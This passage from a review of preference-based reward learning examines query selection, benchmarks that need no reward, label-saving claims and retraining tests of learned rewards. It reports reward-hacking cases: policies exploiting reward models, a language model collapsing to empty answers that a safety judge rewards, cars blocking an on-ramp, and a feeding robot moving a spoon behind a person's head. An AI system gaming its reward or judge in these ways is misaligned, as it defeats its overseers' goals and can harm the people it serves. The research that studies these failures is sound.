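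Researchers can also choose labels with the new setting in mind. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) selects questions by how well the resulting reward is expected to rank a set of behaviours representing the deployment environment. The method treats rewards that rank those behaviours identically as equivalent, so it gains nothing from labels that would only distinguish them elsewhere. In practice, this nearly merges the two targets if somebody can describe the deployment environment in advance.

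### Accuracy only where the policy goes

The other view starts from a puzzle in preference-based reinforcement learning, where programs that pick the most informative pairs for labelling often do barely better than programs that pick at random. In *LEMUR* (2026), for example, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcome gave the robots only a modest gain. The amount of behaviour each query covered mattered much more than which clips the program chose.

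Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A program that tries to improve the reward model as a whole often asks about behaviour the current policy no longer produces. The answers make the reward model more accurate overall but don't help the policy with what it is doing now.

They demonstrate this with an agent that has to learn to cross a square from one corner to the other using only eight labels. PEBBLE often picked clips from places the current policy rarely visited, whether it selected them at random or by disagreement between reward models. Picking clips from the agent's most recent attempts led to much better performance.

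Their remedy, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. It draws pairs at random from the robot's most recent runs, usually the last ten, instead of searching a larger store of old experience for informative ones.
2. Half of the experience that trains the policy also comes from those recent runs, where the reward model should be most accurate.
3. It cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips out of each labelled pair and gives them the same label.

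A simulated teacher that made no mistakes supplied the labels. The table shows some of the results, measured by true return for the walking and running robots and by success rate for the arm.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
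| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average score of the three preference-based methods in all 15 combinations of task and label budget that Hu and colleagues report. On the walker task, it scored higher with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. But each method had only five runs, and the scores varied a lot. On one four-legged task, QPA averaged 670 with a standard deviation of 302.

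The table reports the combined effect of all three changes, so it can't show whether the choice of queries was responsible. Two other experiments are more informative. Adding only the new selection rule to PEBBLE considerably improved its results on three tasks. When QPA drew 20% or 50% of its queries from the whole store of past experience, its performance fell.

These experiments compared fresh clips with clips from a store of old experience, much of it from when the robot was clumsier. They show that fresh clips are more useful than old ones. The store contained no new environments or rare emergencies, so the experiments didn't test whether labels on those would be useful.

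Hu and colleagues support their approach with a bound on how badly the system can misjudge the policy's long-term reward:

average error in estimated long-term reward ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error per step, α is the error from estimating long-term reward imperfectly, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step could accumulate to a total of 1. All the averages are over situations that the current policy visits, so errors in other situations do not appear in the formula. The derivation also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same from one step to the next. The formula covers only how well the system evaluates its current policy, not whether another policy would be better.

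A learned reward can also be useful without matching the true one. In the navigation task, QPA's learned reward penalised detours more strictly than the true reward did. When QPA received labels throughout training, it often learned faster than a policy trained on the true reward, and it ended with a higher score on one of the three tasks tested. Hu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward captures some longer-term consequences that a step-by-step reward leaves out. A benchmark that penalised every difference from the true reward would not measure this benefit.

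Language-model developers already follow a similar principle. Lambert lists the need to collect preferences on answers from the model being trained as one of the two main challenges with preference data, alongside cost and logistics. Someone who did early RLHF work on Gemini said they had to keep collecting preferences and retraining reward models, because otherwise the policy would exploit the reward models and produce nonsense. Another participant in that discussion accepted this as some evidence of poor generalisation, but thought that exploiting a reward model was a largely separate problem, because training selects for answers that exploit it.

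*OPRIDE* (2026) applies the idea to learning from a fixed dataset, where the robot can't collect new clips. It looks for labels that are informative about the best policy instead of the whole reward function, on the grounds that many parts of the reward function don't affect what the best policy does. This goal is more ambitious than accuracy near the current policy, which may still be far from the best one.

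### When the policy moves on

Hu and colleagues introduce their idea with an illustration that also suggests the main objection to it. A robot called Bob is trying to pick up blocks, and the overseer gives him feedback about not harming people. The caption presents this as a mismatch, because Bob still doesn't know how to grasp a block. That's fair if the only aim is for Bob to learn grasping quickly. But someone who plans to put Bob in a room with people would probably consider that label the most important one he received.

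A reward that is accurate only near the current policy may be wrong for a later or stronger one. In another invented example, the cheetah currently trots. The reward model assigns the right reward to trotting but the wrong reward to two movements the robot hasn't tried.

| Movement | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trotting | 5 | 5 |
| Sliding on its back | 1 | 7 |
| Galloping | 8 | 4 |

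The reward model has no error on the current policy's behaviour. It scores sliding higher than trotting, so the robot will probably discover sliding if training continues. Sliding then shows up in the robot's recent clips, the teacher marks it down, and the error disappears. The model scores galloping lower than trotting, so the robot has little reason to gallop, and the teacher may never correct the score. Querying near the policy therefore tends to correct rewards that are too high but not those that are too low.

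*PB²* (2025) makes a similar criticism of QPA, calling it "overly exploitative" and warning that it can leave blind spots in the reward model and trap the robot in a mediocre strategy. *PB²* trains a population of deliberately different agents so that the judge sees more kinds of behaviour. Hu and colleagues would reply that the robot can explore even without exploratory queries. Their learning algorithm rewards some randomness in the robot's movements, and removing that reward hurt performance. Random exploration might produce a gallop, but it is unlikely to produce behaviour that takes a long sequence of coordinated steps.

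Correcting the slide also requires that someone is still supplying labels when the policy changes, and that the first attempt does no lasting harm. Both conditions hold in a simulator but may not hold elsewhere. Hu and colleagues found that on some tasks QPA learned faster than a policy trained on the true reward, then stopped improving after the labelling ended. A stronger learning algorithm makes the lack of new labels a bigger problem, because in a few hours it can find an overrated behaviour that the original policy would never have reached.

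Several recent methods try to get the benefits of both approaches. *UBP2* (2026) favours pairs of clips with high predicted rewards and high reward-model uncertainty, and robots trained this way succeeded earlier than the baselines on most tasks. In the cheetah example, this rule would send the slide for labelling early but might still neglect the gallop, whose predicted reward is low. For language models, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) proposes training first on diverse answers, to learn broadly what the judge likes, and then on high-quality answers, to refine the policy. The method times the switch using a preference model that is assumed to be correct, so a flaw in that model could also cause the switch to happen at the wrong time.

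How much the two views differ depends on what "where the policy goes" includes. If it means only the training environment, the policy-centred view gives no reason to test anything else. If it includes everything the system will do after release, accuracy in unfamiliar situations matters to the extent that the system will meet them, and the policy-centred view is much closer to the critics' view. Even then, developers would have to predict where the policy will go, which depends partly on the reward they are trying to check.

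### What benchmarks would report

Supporters of the identity argument want benchmarks to report how many labels a method needs to reach fixed accuracies on several shifted test sets, with labels from the training setting and the new setting counted separately. Papers would have to report when a method never reached a target accuracy, and they could no longer present a label saving measured only in the training setting as their main result.

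Supporters of the policy-centred view would keep B-Pref's main score, the policy's true return for a given number of labels. During training, they would also repeatedly measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's recent behaviour. They would give much less weight to accuracy over every possible movement, and would not penalise a learned reward that differed from the true one but led to better behaviour.

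An experimenter could collect most of this from the same runs by saving the reward model and a set of the policy's clips at ten points during training. The simulator provides the true reward, so the experimenter can check each saved reward model against it on clips from all ten policies. The scores for matching pairs show whether the reward model was accurate for the policy it was training. The scores for early reward models on later policies show how quickly a reward model goes out of date, which would answer part of the objection to QPA. Covering a stronger learner would also require clips from policies trained with other algorithms, and covering new environments would require building them.

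## Are the reported savings real?

On some popular benchmarks, a system can reach the same score without any labels, so reported label savings on those benchmarks mean little.

### Good scores without a reward

These benchmarks test offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded behaviour without practising in the environment. To use preferences, researchers show a judge pairs of recorded clips, fit a reward model to the judge's preference labels, and use the model to score every step in the recordings. An offline algorithm then trains a policy on the scored recordings. D4RL, a widely used benchmark collection, contains recordings of simulated robots, mazes and traffic, along with the true rewards.

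Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether D4RL tasks need a reward. They replaced the reward at every step with zero, or with the average reward across the dataset, so it no longer distinguished good steps from bad ones. The table shows the true return of the resulting policies, averaged over three runs of one algorithm.

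| Recordings | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Cheetah, medium quality | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| Cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 | 0% |
| Cheetah, random movement | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20% |
| Merging traffic, random control | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 58% |
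| U-shaped maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 87% |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86% |

The last column shows how much the policy loses without the true reward:

share lost = (true reward's score − best alternative) / (true reward's score − worst alternative)

The alternatives are the constant reward, the zero reward and the random policy. If the best alternative beats the true reward, the share is zero.

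On the hopper, a one-legged robot, a constant reward worked slightly better than the true one. Shin and colleagues conclude that expert recordings make reward learning unnecessary, because many offline algorithms largely imitate their training data. With a reward of zero everywhere, the algorithm in the table only imitates. The cheetah's expert row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm did poorly on that dataset even with the true reward, earning only about a ninth of what it earned with medium-quality recordings.

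The mazes do need a reward, because their recordings show a ball travelling between randomly chosen places and only the reward identifies the destination. For their own experiments, Shin and colleagues kept the five datasets where the loss was about 20% or more, namely the last four in the table and one of a robot working in a kitchen.

### Why a wrong reward can still work

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies using five algorithms and three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several hopper and walker datasets, two of the algorithms generally produced good policies from all three wrong rewards. In a few cases, these policies were better than those trained on the true reward.

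Part of the explanation is that many offline algorithms are pessimistic. Because they can't try an action to see what happens, they assume the worst about anything the recordings don't cover. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of zero, and the algorithm assigns a value of −1,000 to unrecorded situations. The hopper's recordings stop when it falls, so a lurch that leads to a fall has a value close to −1,000, while continuing to hop has a value of zero, and the policy learns to hop. Even if reversing the true reward made each hop worth −1, an endless series of hops would add up to only −100 with a discount factor of 0.99, which is still much better than falling.

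The recordings also have to favour good behaviour. For the hopper, the longest recordings tend to be the best, so a policy that avoids running out of data also avoids falling. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a key and some lava, where recordings that touched the lava stopped early. A policy trained on this data by plain imitation failed to reach the key, but policies trained with a pessimistic algorithm reached it with each of the three wrong rewards.

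The reward matters when the recordings lack that bias. The cheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also generally did worse than the true reward on hopper and walker data that mixed behaviour from many stages of training, because a policy can stay within such varied data in many ways. The choice of algorithm matters too. Shin and colleagues had found that, with their algorithm, a constant reward worked as well as the true one on the hopper's mixed data.

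The usual D4RL score doesn't separate what a policy learned from the reward from what it got from the recordings. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) gives the formula:

score = 100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

For the walker, the random policy's return is 1.63 and the expert's is 4,592.3, so a policy with a return of 3,000 scores about 65. Imitation and caution alone could produce that score. Li and colleagues therefore recommend also training each algorithm on wrong rewards, to measure how much of its score depends on the reward.

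This criticism doesn't apply directly to B-Pref, because its robots practise in the simulator and can explore beyond familiar behaviour. Li and colleagues note that this kind of online learning is known to be sensitive to the reward.

### A hundred labels against the true reward

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most offline preference papers had relied on D4RL. They built new datasets by recording a simulated robot arm as it learned, generally stopping when it succeeded about half the time. They then checked that policies trained on wrong rewards failed. When the arm had to press a button from above with a wall in the way, policies trained on the true reward succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 2% for a reward of zero, 1% for random rewards and 0% for reversed rewards.

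Li and colleagues found that pessimistic algorithms often worked despite wrong rewards on similar arm tasks, but the recordings in that study came from scripted policies with added noise. Whether a benchmark needs a reward seems to depend on its recordings at least as much as on the task.

LiRE, a method from Choi and colleagues, gets more comparisons out of each label by ranking clips. It places each new clip in a sorted list by comparing it first with the middle clip, then with the middle clip of the half where it belongs, and so on. Sorting eight clips this way takes at most 17 labels and yields all 28 pairs. In the experiments, each label produced about 11 pairs on average.

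LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = R(A) / [R(A) + R(B)]

The predictions stay the same only if each clip's new total is the exponential of its old one. Clips with old totals of 1, 2 and 3 now get 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Their order is unchanged, but the gap between the best two grows from 1 to 12.7.

On the button task with the wall, policies trained with LiRE on 500 labels succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% for policies trained on the true reward. Choi and colleagues report that even 100 labels were enough for LiRE to beat both the true reward and standard methods that used 2,000 labels. The exact number needed to beat the true reward is uncertain, since an appendix lists a success rate of 53% for 200 labels, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The advantage at 500 and 1,000 labels is much clearer.

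The simulated teacher based its labels only on the true reward, so they contained no extra information about the task. The learned reward must have beaten the true one because the algorithm could learn from it more easily. The true reward gives partial credit at every step, whereas the score counts only completed tasks. Choi and colleagues suspect that LiRE's wider reward gaps help the policy tell the best behaviour from merely good behaviour.

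The success rate measures how useful a reward is to one training algorithm, so a distorted reward can score higher than an exact copy of the true one. A score above the true reward's therefore doesn't mean that 100 labels captured the goal more accurately than the true reward does.

The comparison also depends on how well the experimenters trained the baseline. Every result in this table used 500 labels.

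| Task | Standard method | New formula only | Ranked lists only | Both (LiRE) | Standard method, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 10% | 37% | 13% | 67% | 33% |
| Pressing a button, with a wall | 0% | 8% | 1% | 79% | 25% |
| Closing a box | 10% | 11% | 23% | 52% | 32% |
| Pulling a lever | 51% | 70% | 58% | 96% | 76% |

For the last column, the standard reward model went through the labelled data 5,000 times instead of 300. On all four tasks, this helped much more than doubling the number of labels, which never raised the success rate by more than seven points. LiRE still has a clear advantage on these tasks, but part of its apparent label saving comes from comparing it with an undertrained reward model.

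### Choosing pairs or drawing them at random

Active selection is the most direct way to save labels, and its natural baseline is to label random pairs. Shin and colleagues compared the two using a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. Their active method picked the pairs on which the predictions of several reward models differed most. The scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for one trained on the true reward. The column for policies trained without labels shows their earlier results converted to the same scale.

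| Recordings | No labels, constant or zero reward | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| Medium maze | −11 | 72 | 86 |
| Cheetah, random movement | 80 | 96 | 114 |
| Merging traffic, random control | −73 | 110 | 89 |
| Cheetah, medium quality | 97 | 102 | 103 |
| Hopper, medium quality | 104 | 90 | 94 |

On the hopper, chosen pairs beat random ones by about three points, but a constant reward beat both, so that result provides almost no evidence about label efficiency. The maze results are much better evidence, because policies without labels did very badly there and chosen pairs beat random ones by about 15 points. On the traffic task, random pairs won by 21 points. Shin and colleagues write that selecting by disagreement beat random pairs on all five tasks they had kept, but in their results it did so on four.

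*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test for language models. It used four models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate good answers, then trained for 625 steps with an online version of DPO, in which it kept writing new answers for a judge to compare. Each experiment drew on 10,000 examples about harmlessness, helpfulness or following instructions.

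The judges included DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model; Skywork, a strong reward model; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three sizes of GPT-5. The judge in each experiment also determined the trained model's win rate against the starting model. Oh and colleagues measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether the model was losing general ability.

The active method first found the prompts for which the model's answers were least predictable, then chose the pairs of answers with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. The table shows six of the 27 comparisons, each averaged over three runs.

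| Model | Data | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | GPT-5 | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmlessness | Skywork | 61% | 62% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2B | Harmlessness | Beaver | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
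| Gemma-2B | Harmlessness | DeBERTa | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Instructions | DeBERTa | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Active selection had the higher average win rate in ten of the 27 comparisons, and random selection had the higher rate in the other 17. Random selection won all six comparisons that used GPT-5 judges. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and nine seconds with random selection.

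The Gemma-2B results are the strongest evidence for active selection. On the harmlessness data, with two of the judges, random selection caused large average losses on the benchmarks, while active selection preserved the model's abilities. Win rates can fail to show this kind of collapse. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. An empty answer can't contain anything harmful, which may be why a safety judge rated it higher.

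That protection was not reliable. Benchmark losses with the Beaver judge varied so much that one collapsed run out of three could account for nearly all the average loss. In the last row of the table, active selection led to a severe loss and random selection did not. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make fragile training more stable, but they don't recommend it as a default.

Their experiment is a limited test of label savings. It covers only one active method and no model larger than 7 billion parameters. It also compares results only after the full budget is used, so it would not show whether a method had reached the same win rate with half the labels.

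Whether the extra time matters depends on whether humans or an AI supply the labels. If the processor costs $4 an hour to rent, an extra 172 seconds costs about 19 cents. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs at least $1, so the extra computing would pay for itself if it saved one human label every five cycles. An AI label costs less than a cent, so the extra computing would have to save at least 20 of them every cycle.

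### From simulated teachers to people

People may not apply the same reward to every pair, as a simulated teacher does. Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested labels from both sources in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Their method, PreferenceEKF, summarises a reward model's uncertainty in 200 numbers and updates them after each label, instead of retraining several networks. They compared it with four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 D4RL datasets, giving each method eight initial labels and 60 more for pairs it selected.

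Zhou and Biyik's main score measures the reward model directly, so the problems with D4RL policies don't affect it. The score is the average log-likelihood on 3,000 unseen pairs, where log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the teacher's choice. A model that always gives that choice an 80% probability scores −0.22, and one that always gives it 50% scores −0.69. They averaged the score over the whole run to reward fast learning.

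With simulated labels, active selection improved this average by 0.12 for an ensemble of five networks, and by 0.03 and 0.04 for two other methods. The gain for PreferenceEKF was only 0.01, which was not statistically significant, and a method based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, did slightly worse with active selection. PreferenceEKF was still 0.05 ahead of the ensemble when both used active selection. A better learner therefore saved more labels here than a better choice of pairs, since PreferenceEKF with random pairs would still have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with active selection.

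The gains also depended on the rule for choosing pairs. They appeared when Zhou and Biyik picked the pair whose answer was expected to reveal the most about the reward model's parameters. When they instead picked pairs on which sampled reward models disagreed, or pairs whose answer was hardest to predict, active selection no longer helped either of the two best methods.

When crowd workers supplied the preference labels, none of the five methods did better by choosing its pairs, and none predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that different workers had different preferences, which a single reward can't represent. If two workers disagree about what counts as good behaviour, a method that selects uncertain pairs may keep selecting the ones they disagree on, and more labels won't resolve the disagreement. But the experiment replaced one simulated teacher with many real people, so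 it can't show whether the poor results came from disagreement between workers, ordinary mistakes or something else about human judgement.

Two small studies suggest that human labels are not a problem in themselves. Shin and colleagues asked six people to teach a simulated agent to reach a target location in the medium maze. Choosing pairs by disagreement worked best, scoring 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Combining everyone's labels gave better results than most individuals' labels did, perhaps because everyone was teaching the same goal. In Choi and colleagues' study, one author gave 200 labels for each method on a button task. LiRE reached a 91% success rate, compared with 43% for ordinary random pairs using the same formula. That result supports ranked lists rather than active selection, and the person giving the labels knew the method well.

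Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the learned rewards. The policies from all the active methods scored similarly, equal to or slightly below those trained on the true reward. Every reward model may have been good enough, but similar policy scores are weak evidence that the rewards were equally good, because the recordings included hopper and walker data of the kind on which Li and colleagues had found that wrong rewards could work.

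### When choosing labels seems to help

The largest claimed saving for language models, by Asghari and colleagues, doesn't isolate the effect of choosing informative pairs. Their tenfold figure compares offline training with an online system that estimates its uncertainty, chooses informative pairs and adds a small positive nudge to each training signal. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that offline training can't adapt its questions as training goes on. Part of the saving may therefore come from labelling new answers during training. A developer who already does that should expect a smaller gain from choosing informative pairs.

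The baselines, labellers and scores all differ between studies:

| Study | Baseline | Labeller | Score | Result for active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Offline training | AI judge | Win rate | Tenfold saving, combined with other changes |
| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs, also online | AI judges | Win rate and benchmarks | No consistent gain |
| Shin and colleagues | Random pairs | Simulated teacher | Policy's return | Gains on four of the five tasks they kept |
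| Zhou and Biyik | Random pairs | Simulated teacher | Prediction of unseen labels | Gain depends on the learner and selection rule |
| Zhou and Biyik | Random pairs | Crowd workers | Prediction of unseen labels | No gain |
| Zhao and Jun | Random pairs and other selection rules | Existing preference dataset | Quality of the best answer out of eight, rated by two reward models | Modest gains, some indistinguishable from zero |

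Zhao and Jun tested their selection rule on 1,000 prompts that were not in the training pool. Their reward model picked one of eight answers to each prompt, and they measured how much better its picks were than random ones. Their rule did better overall than the alternatives according to both judges, though its advantage was smaller over D-optimal design, a standard rule for spreading labels efficiently, than over an older uncertainty-based rule. The reported percentages are easy to misread because they compare gains over random picks rather than raw scores. If a baseline's picks beat random answers by 2 points and the new method's beat them by 2.1, the reported improvement is 5%.

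The variety of the available pairs probably explains some of the disagreement. ActiveUltraFeedback took its answers from 30 different models and did much better with chosen pairs than with random ones. Oh and colleagues took all of theirs from the model being trained. Both methods looked for answers that were far apart in quality, but one model's answers to the same prompt are likely to be more alike than answers from 30 models. Oh and colleagues also suggest that a model's own recent answers are already so relevant to its training that almost any pair is useful. None of these studies changed only the variety of the pairs, so the effect of variety still needs a direct test.

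Active selection looks most promising when the available pairs vary widely, the learner's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and the judges apply the same standard. Human labels also need to be expensive enough to justify the extra computing. There is much less reason to expect a large saving when a system already collects labels on fresh answers from a capable model. A developer in that position should test active selection against random pairs collected in the same way, using the people who will supply the labels.

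## Does success in training show that the right reward was learned?

Preference-based reinforcement learning produces a policy and a reward model, and most papers score only the policy. A policy that earns a high true return does not show that the reward model has captured the goal, because the two were trained together. At each stage the reward model only had to push the current policy in a useful direction, and it could have been wrong about almost everything else. The retraining test checks for this by freezing the reward model and using it to train a second, randomly initialized policy.

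### Training a second policy

McKinney and colleagues ran this test on the simulated cheetah, whose true reward depends on forward speed, with a penalty for forceful movements. A simulated teacher compared 50-step clips using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picked the worse one. Every run used 2,000 labels on randomly drawn pairs, collected over 50 rounds. Only the amount of time the policy trained between rounds varied, from one million to eight million steps in total per run.

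For each amount of practice, the experiment included ten runs of reward learning and five new policies trained on each of the ten learned rewards, for a total of 50 retrained policies. More practice raised the original policy's true return but lowered that of the retrained policies.

All of these runs used the same number of labels. The usual benchmark, which scores the original policy at a fixed label budget, would rank the eight-million-step runs first and count their extra training as a gain in label efficiency. The retraining test gives the opposite ranking, because those runs produced the worst rewards.

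McKinney and colleagues think the labelled clips are responsible. In an example run with one million steps, the clips showed behaviour ranging from poor to good. In an example run with eight million steps, most clips showed high-reward behaviour, because the policy had more time to improve between rounds. A reward model fitted to such clips may overfit to good running and learn little about the transition from flailing to running, which every new policy must go through. They didn't test this hypothesis by changing the clips while keeping the amount of practice fixed.

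Their other main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid of cells. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into an inside room and an outside room. The agent earns reward for staying inside, and it usually does. The labels therefore contain little information about the outside room, and the reward model's scores there are largely guesswork. One outside cell scored far too high can be enough to make a new policy leave the inside room.

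When the reward model was a single network, some retrained policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues then averaged five networks, each fitted to a different resampling of the labels. Over 20 runs, every retrained policy did at least as well as its original. The averaging had almost no effect on the original policies, so the usual score would not have revealed the improvement in the retrained ones.

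Averaging helps because wrong guesses partly cancel. Suppose a cell in the inside room is worth 10, and a network's guesses for 50 unvisited outside cells scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that it rates at least one of them above 10 is about 68%. Averaging the guesses of five networks reduces the standard deviation to 5/√5, or about 2.2, and the chance drops to roughly 0.02%. This assumes that the networks make independent mistakes. If all five learn the same shortcut, averaging doesn't remove it.

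McKinney and colleagues are cautious about generalizing these results. In a smaller gridworld, extra practice did not harm retraining as it had with the cheetah. All their tasks were simple, and the cheetah's true reward is close to a weighted sum of what the reward model observes. Others have seen retraining fail on Atari games, but nobody knows whether the cause is the same, or whether averaging several networks would help in larger systems.

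### What a pass or a failure means

A retrained policy can fail for two reasons. The reward may favour bad behaviour, or it may favour good behaviour but give an untrained policy too little guidance to find it. One way to tell which reason applies is to use the learned reward to score both the failed policy and a good policy trained on the true reward. If the failed policy scores higher, the reward is wrong. If the good policy scores higher, the learning algorithm has failed to find the behaviour the reward favours.

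Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made this comparison on several tasks, including the cheetah, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They fitted each reward to a fixed set of labels and then trained a fresh policy on it, so all their main experiments resemble retraining tests. With 780 labels, the cheetah's learned reward scored the policy trained on it at 1,608 and the good policy at 1,101, so the reward was wrong. With 52,326 labels, it scored the new policy at 191 and the good policy at 816, which is the correct order. The new policy still did badly, with a true return of 1,237 compared with 3,447 for the good one, and Tien and colleagues attributed this failure to the reinforcement learning.

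The cheetah's reward can be learned from enough labels, at least when the recordings are varied. The varied recordings came from an expert policy with different amounts of random movement mixed in, and ranged from skilled running to flailing. McKinney and colleagues' longest runs lacked that variety.

Retraining can succeed even when the learned reward is wrong. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model for a grid where the agent has to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block. They fed the network made-up images and found that it had instead learned to output 1 if no goal block is visible and 0 if one is. The two rules agree in the training environment because the block disappears from view only when the agent covers it.

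Policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. This held even in a new version of the grid with a goal in both corners, where the learned reward's outputs were quite different from the true ones. But if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, this reward would send the agent straight to it. A retraining test in the original environment would not have caught this error. Michaud and colleagues had fitted the network directly to true reward values, which should be easier than learning from comparisons.

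### Retraining on a repaired reward

The most recent retraining results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a human-written reward and uses preferences to correct it. In one task, the human-written reward is for high average speed on a highway, and self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge and slow the traffic.

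Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction to the written reward. In each round, a simulated teacher compares runs of the current policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. If the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, PBRR mostly lowers the reward for the worse run and leaves the better run's reward unchanged. This suits written rewards that are too high for some bad behaviour, as in the traffic example.

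Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards for three tasks and trained new policies from different random starts. The new policies came close to the best achievable return in traffic control, pandemic planning and glucose monitoring, where the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. When they trained the new policies for longer than PBRR had trained its own, performance held steady or improved in traffic control and pandemic planning but eventually got worse in glucose monitoring.

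The PBRR paper suggests training any new policy for the same number of steps as PBRR used during the repair. This is reasonable advice for repeating the same training, but less useful to someone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm.

PBRR may have an advantage in this test because it starts with a reward that already contains information about the task. It also trains at least one new policy each time it updates the reward, so the labeled behavior doesn't come from a single, gradually improving policy. But policies were retrained only on PBRR's rewards, so the experiment can't show whether rewards learned from scratch would have done worse. PBRR also used many simulated labels, with 1,521 comparisons per round in glucose monitoring.

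### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

The usual direct check on a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held back from training. Tien and colleagues show how little this can reveal. Their main tasks were moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. An error-free simulated teacher supplied the labels. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on 1,770 unseen pairs and the performance of the policies trained with that model, averaged over three runs.

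| Task | Labels | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Policy's true return | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 780 | 93.9% | −13 | 4% |
| | 7,140 | 96.2% | −12 | 5% |
| | 52,326 | 96.6% | −43 | 10% |
| | *True reward* | | −6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | −153 | 6% |
| | 7,140 | 96.0% | −45 | 44% |
| | 52,326 | 97.6% | −27 | 60% |
| | *True reward* | | 129 | 99% |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | −57 | 0% |
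| | 7,140 | 91.8% | −68 | 0.3% |
| | 52,326 | 92.8% | −47 | 1% |
| | *True reward* | | 248 | 97% |

In all nine cases, the learned reward scored the poor policy trained on it higher than the good policy trained on the true reward. These rewards were therefore wrong, and better reinforcement learning would not have fixed them.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Fast spinning was slightly more common in the good recordings, so the reward model gave a small bonus for it, and the policy spun far faster than anything in the labelled data. In the feeding task, the true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth on any side, but the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth from front to back. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance to the mouth, and positions in front of the mouth count as positive:

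| Spoon's position | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | +10 |

In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approaches from the front, where the two rewards are identical. The policy learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

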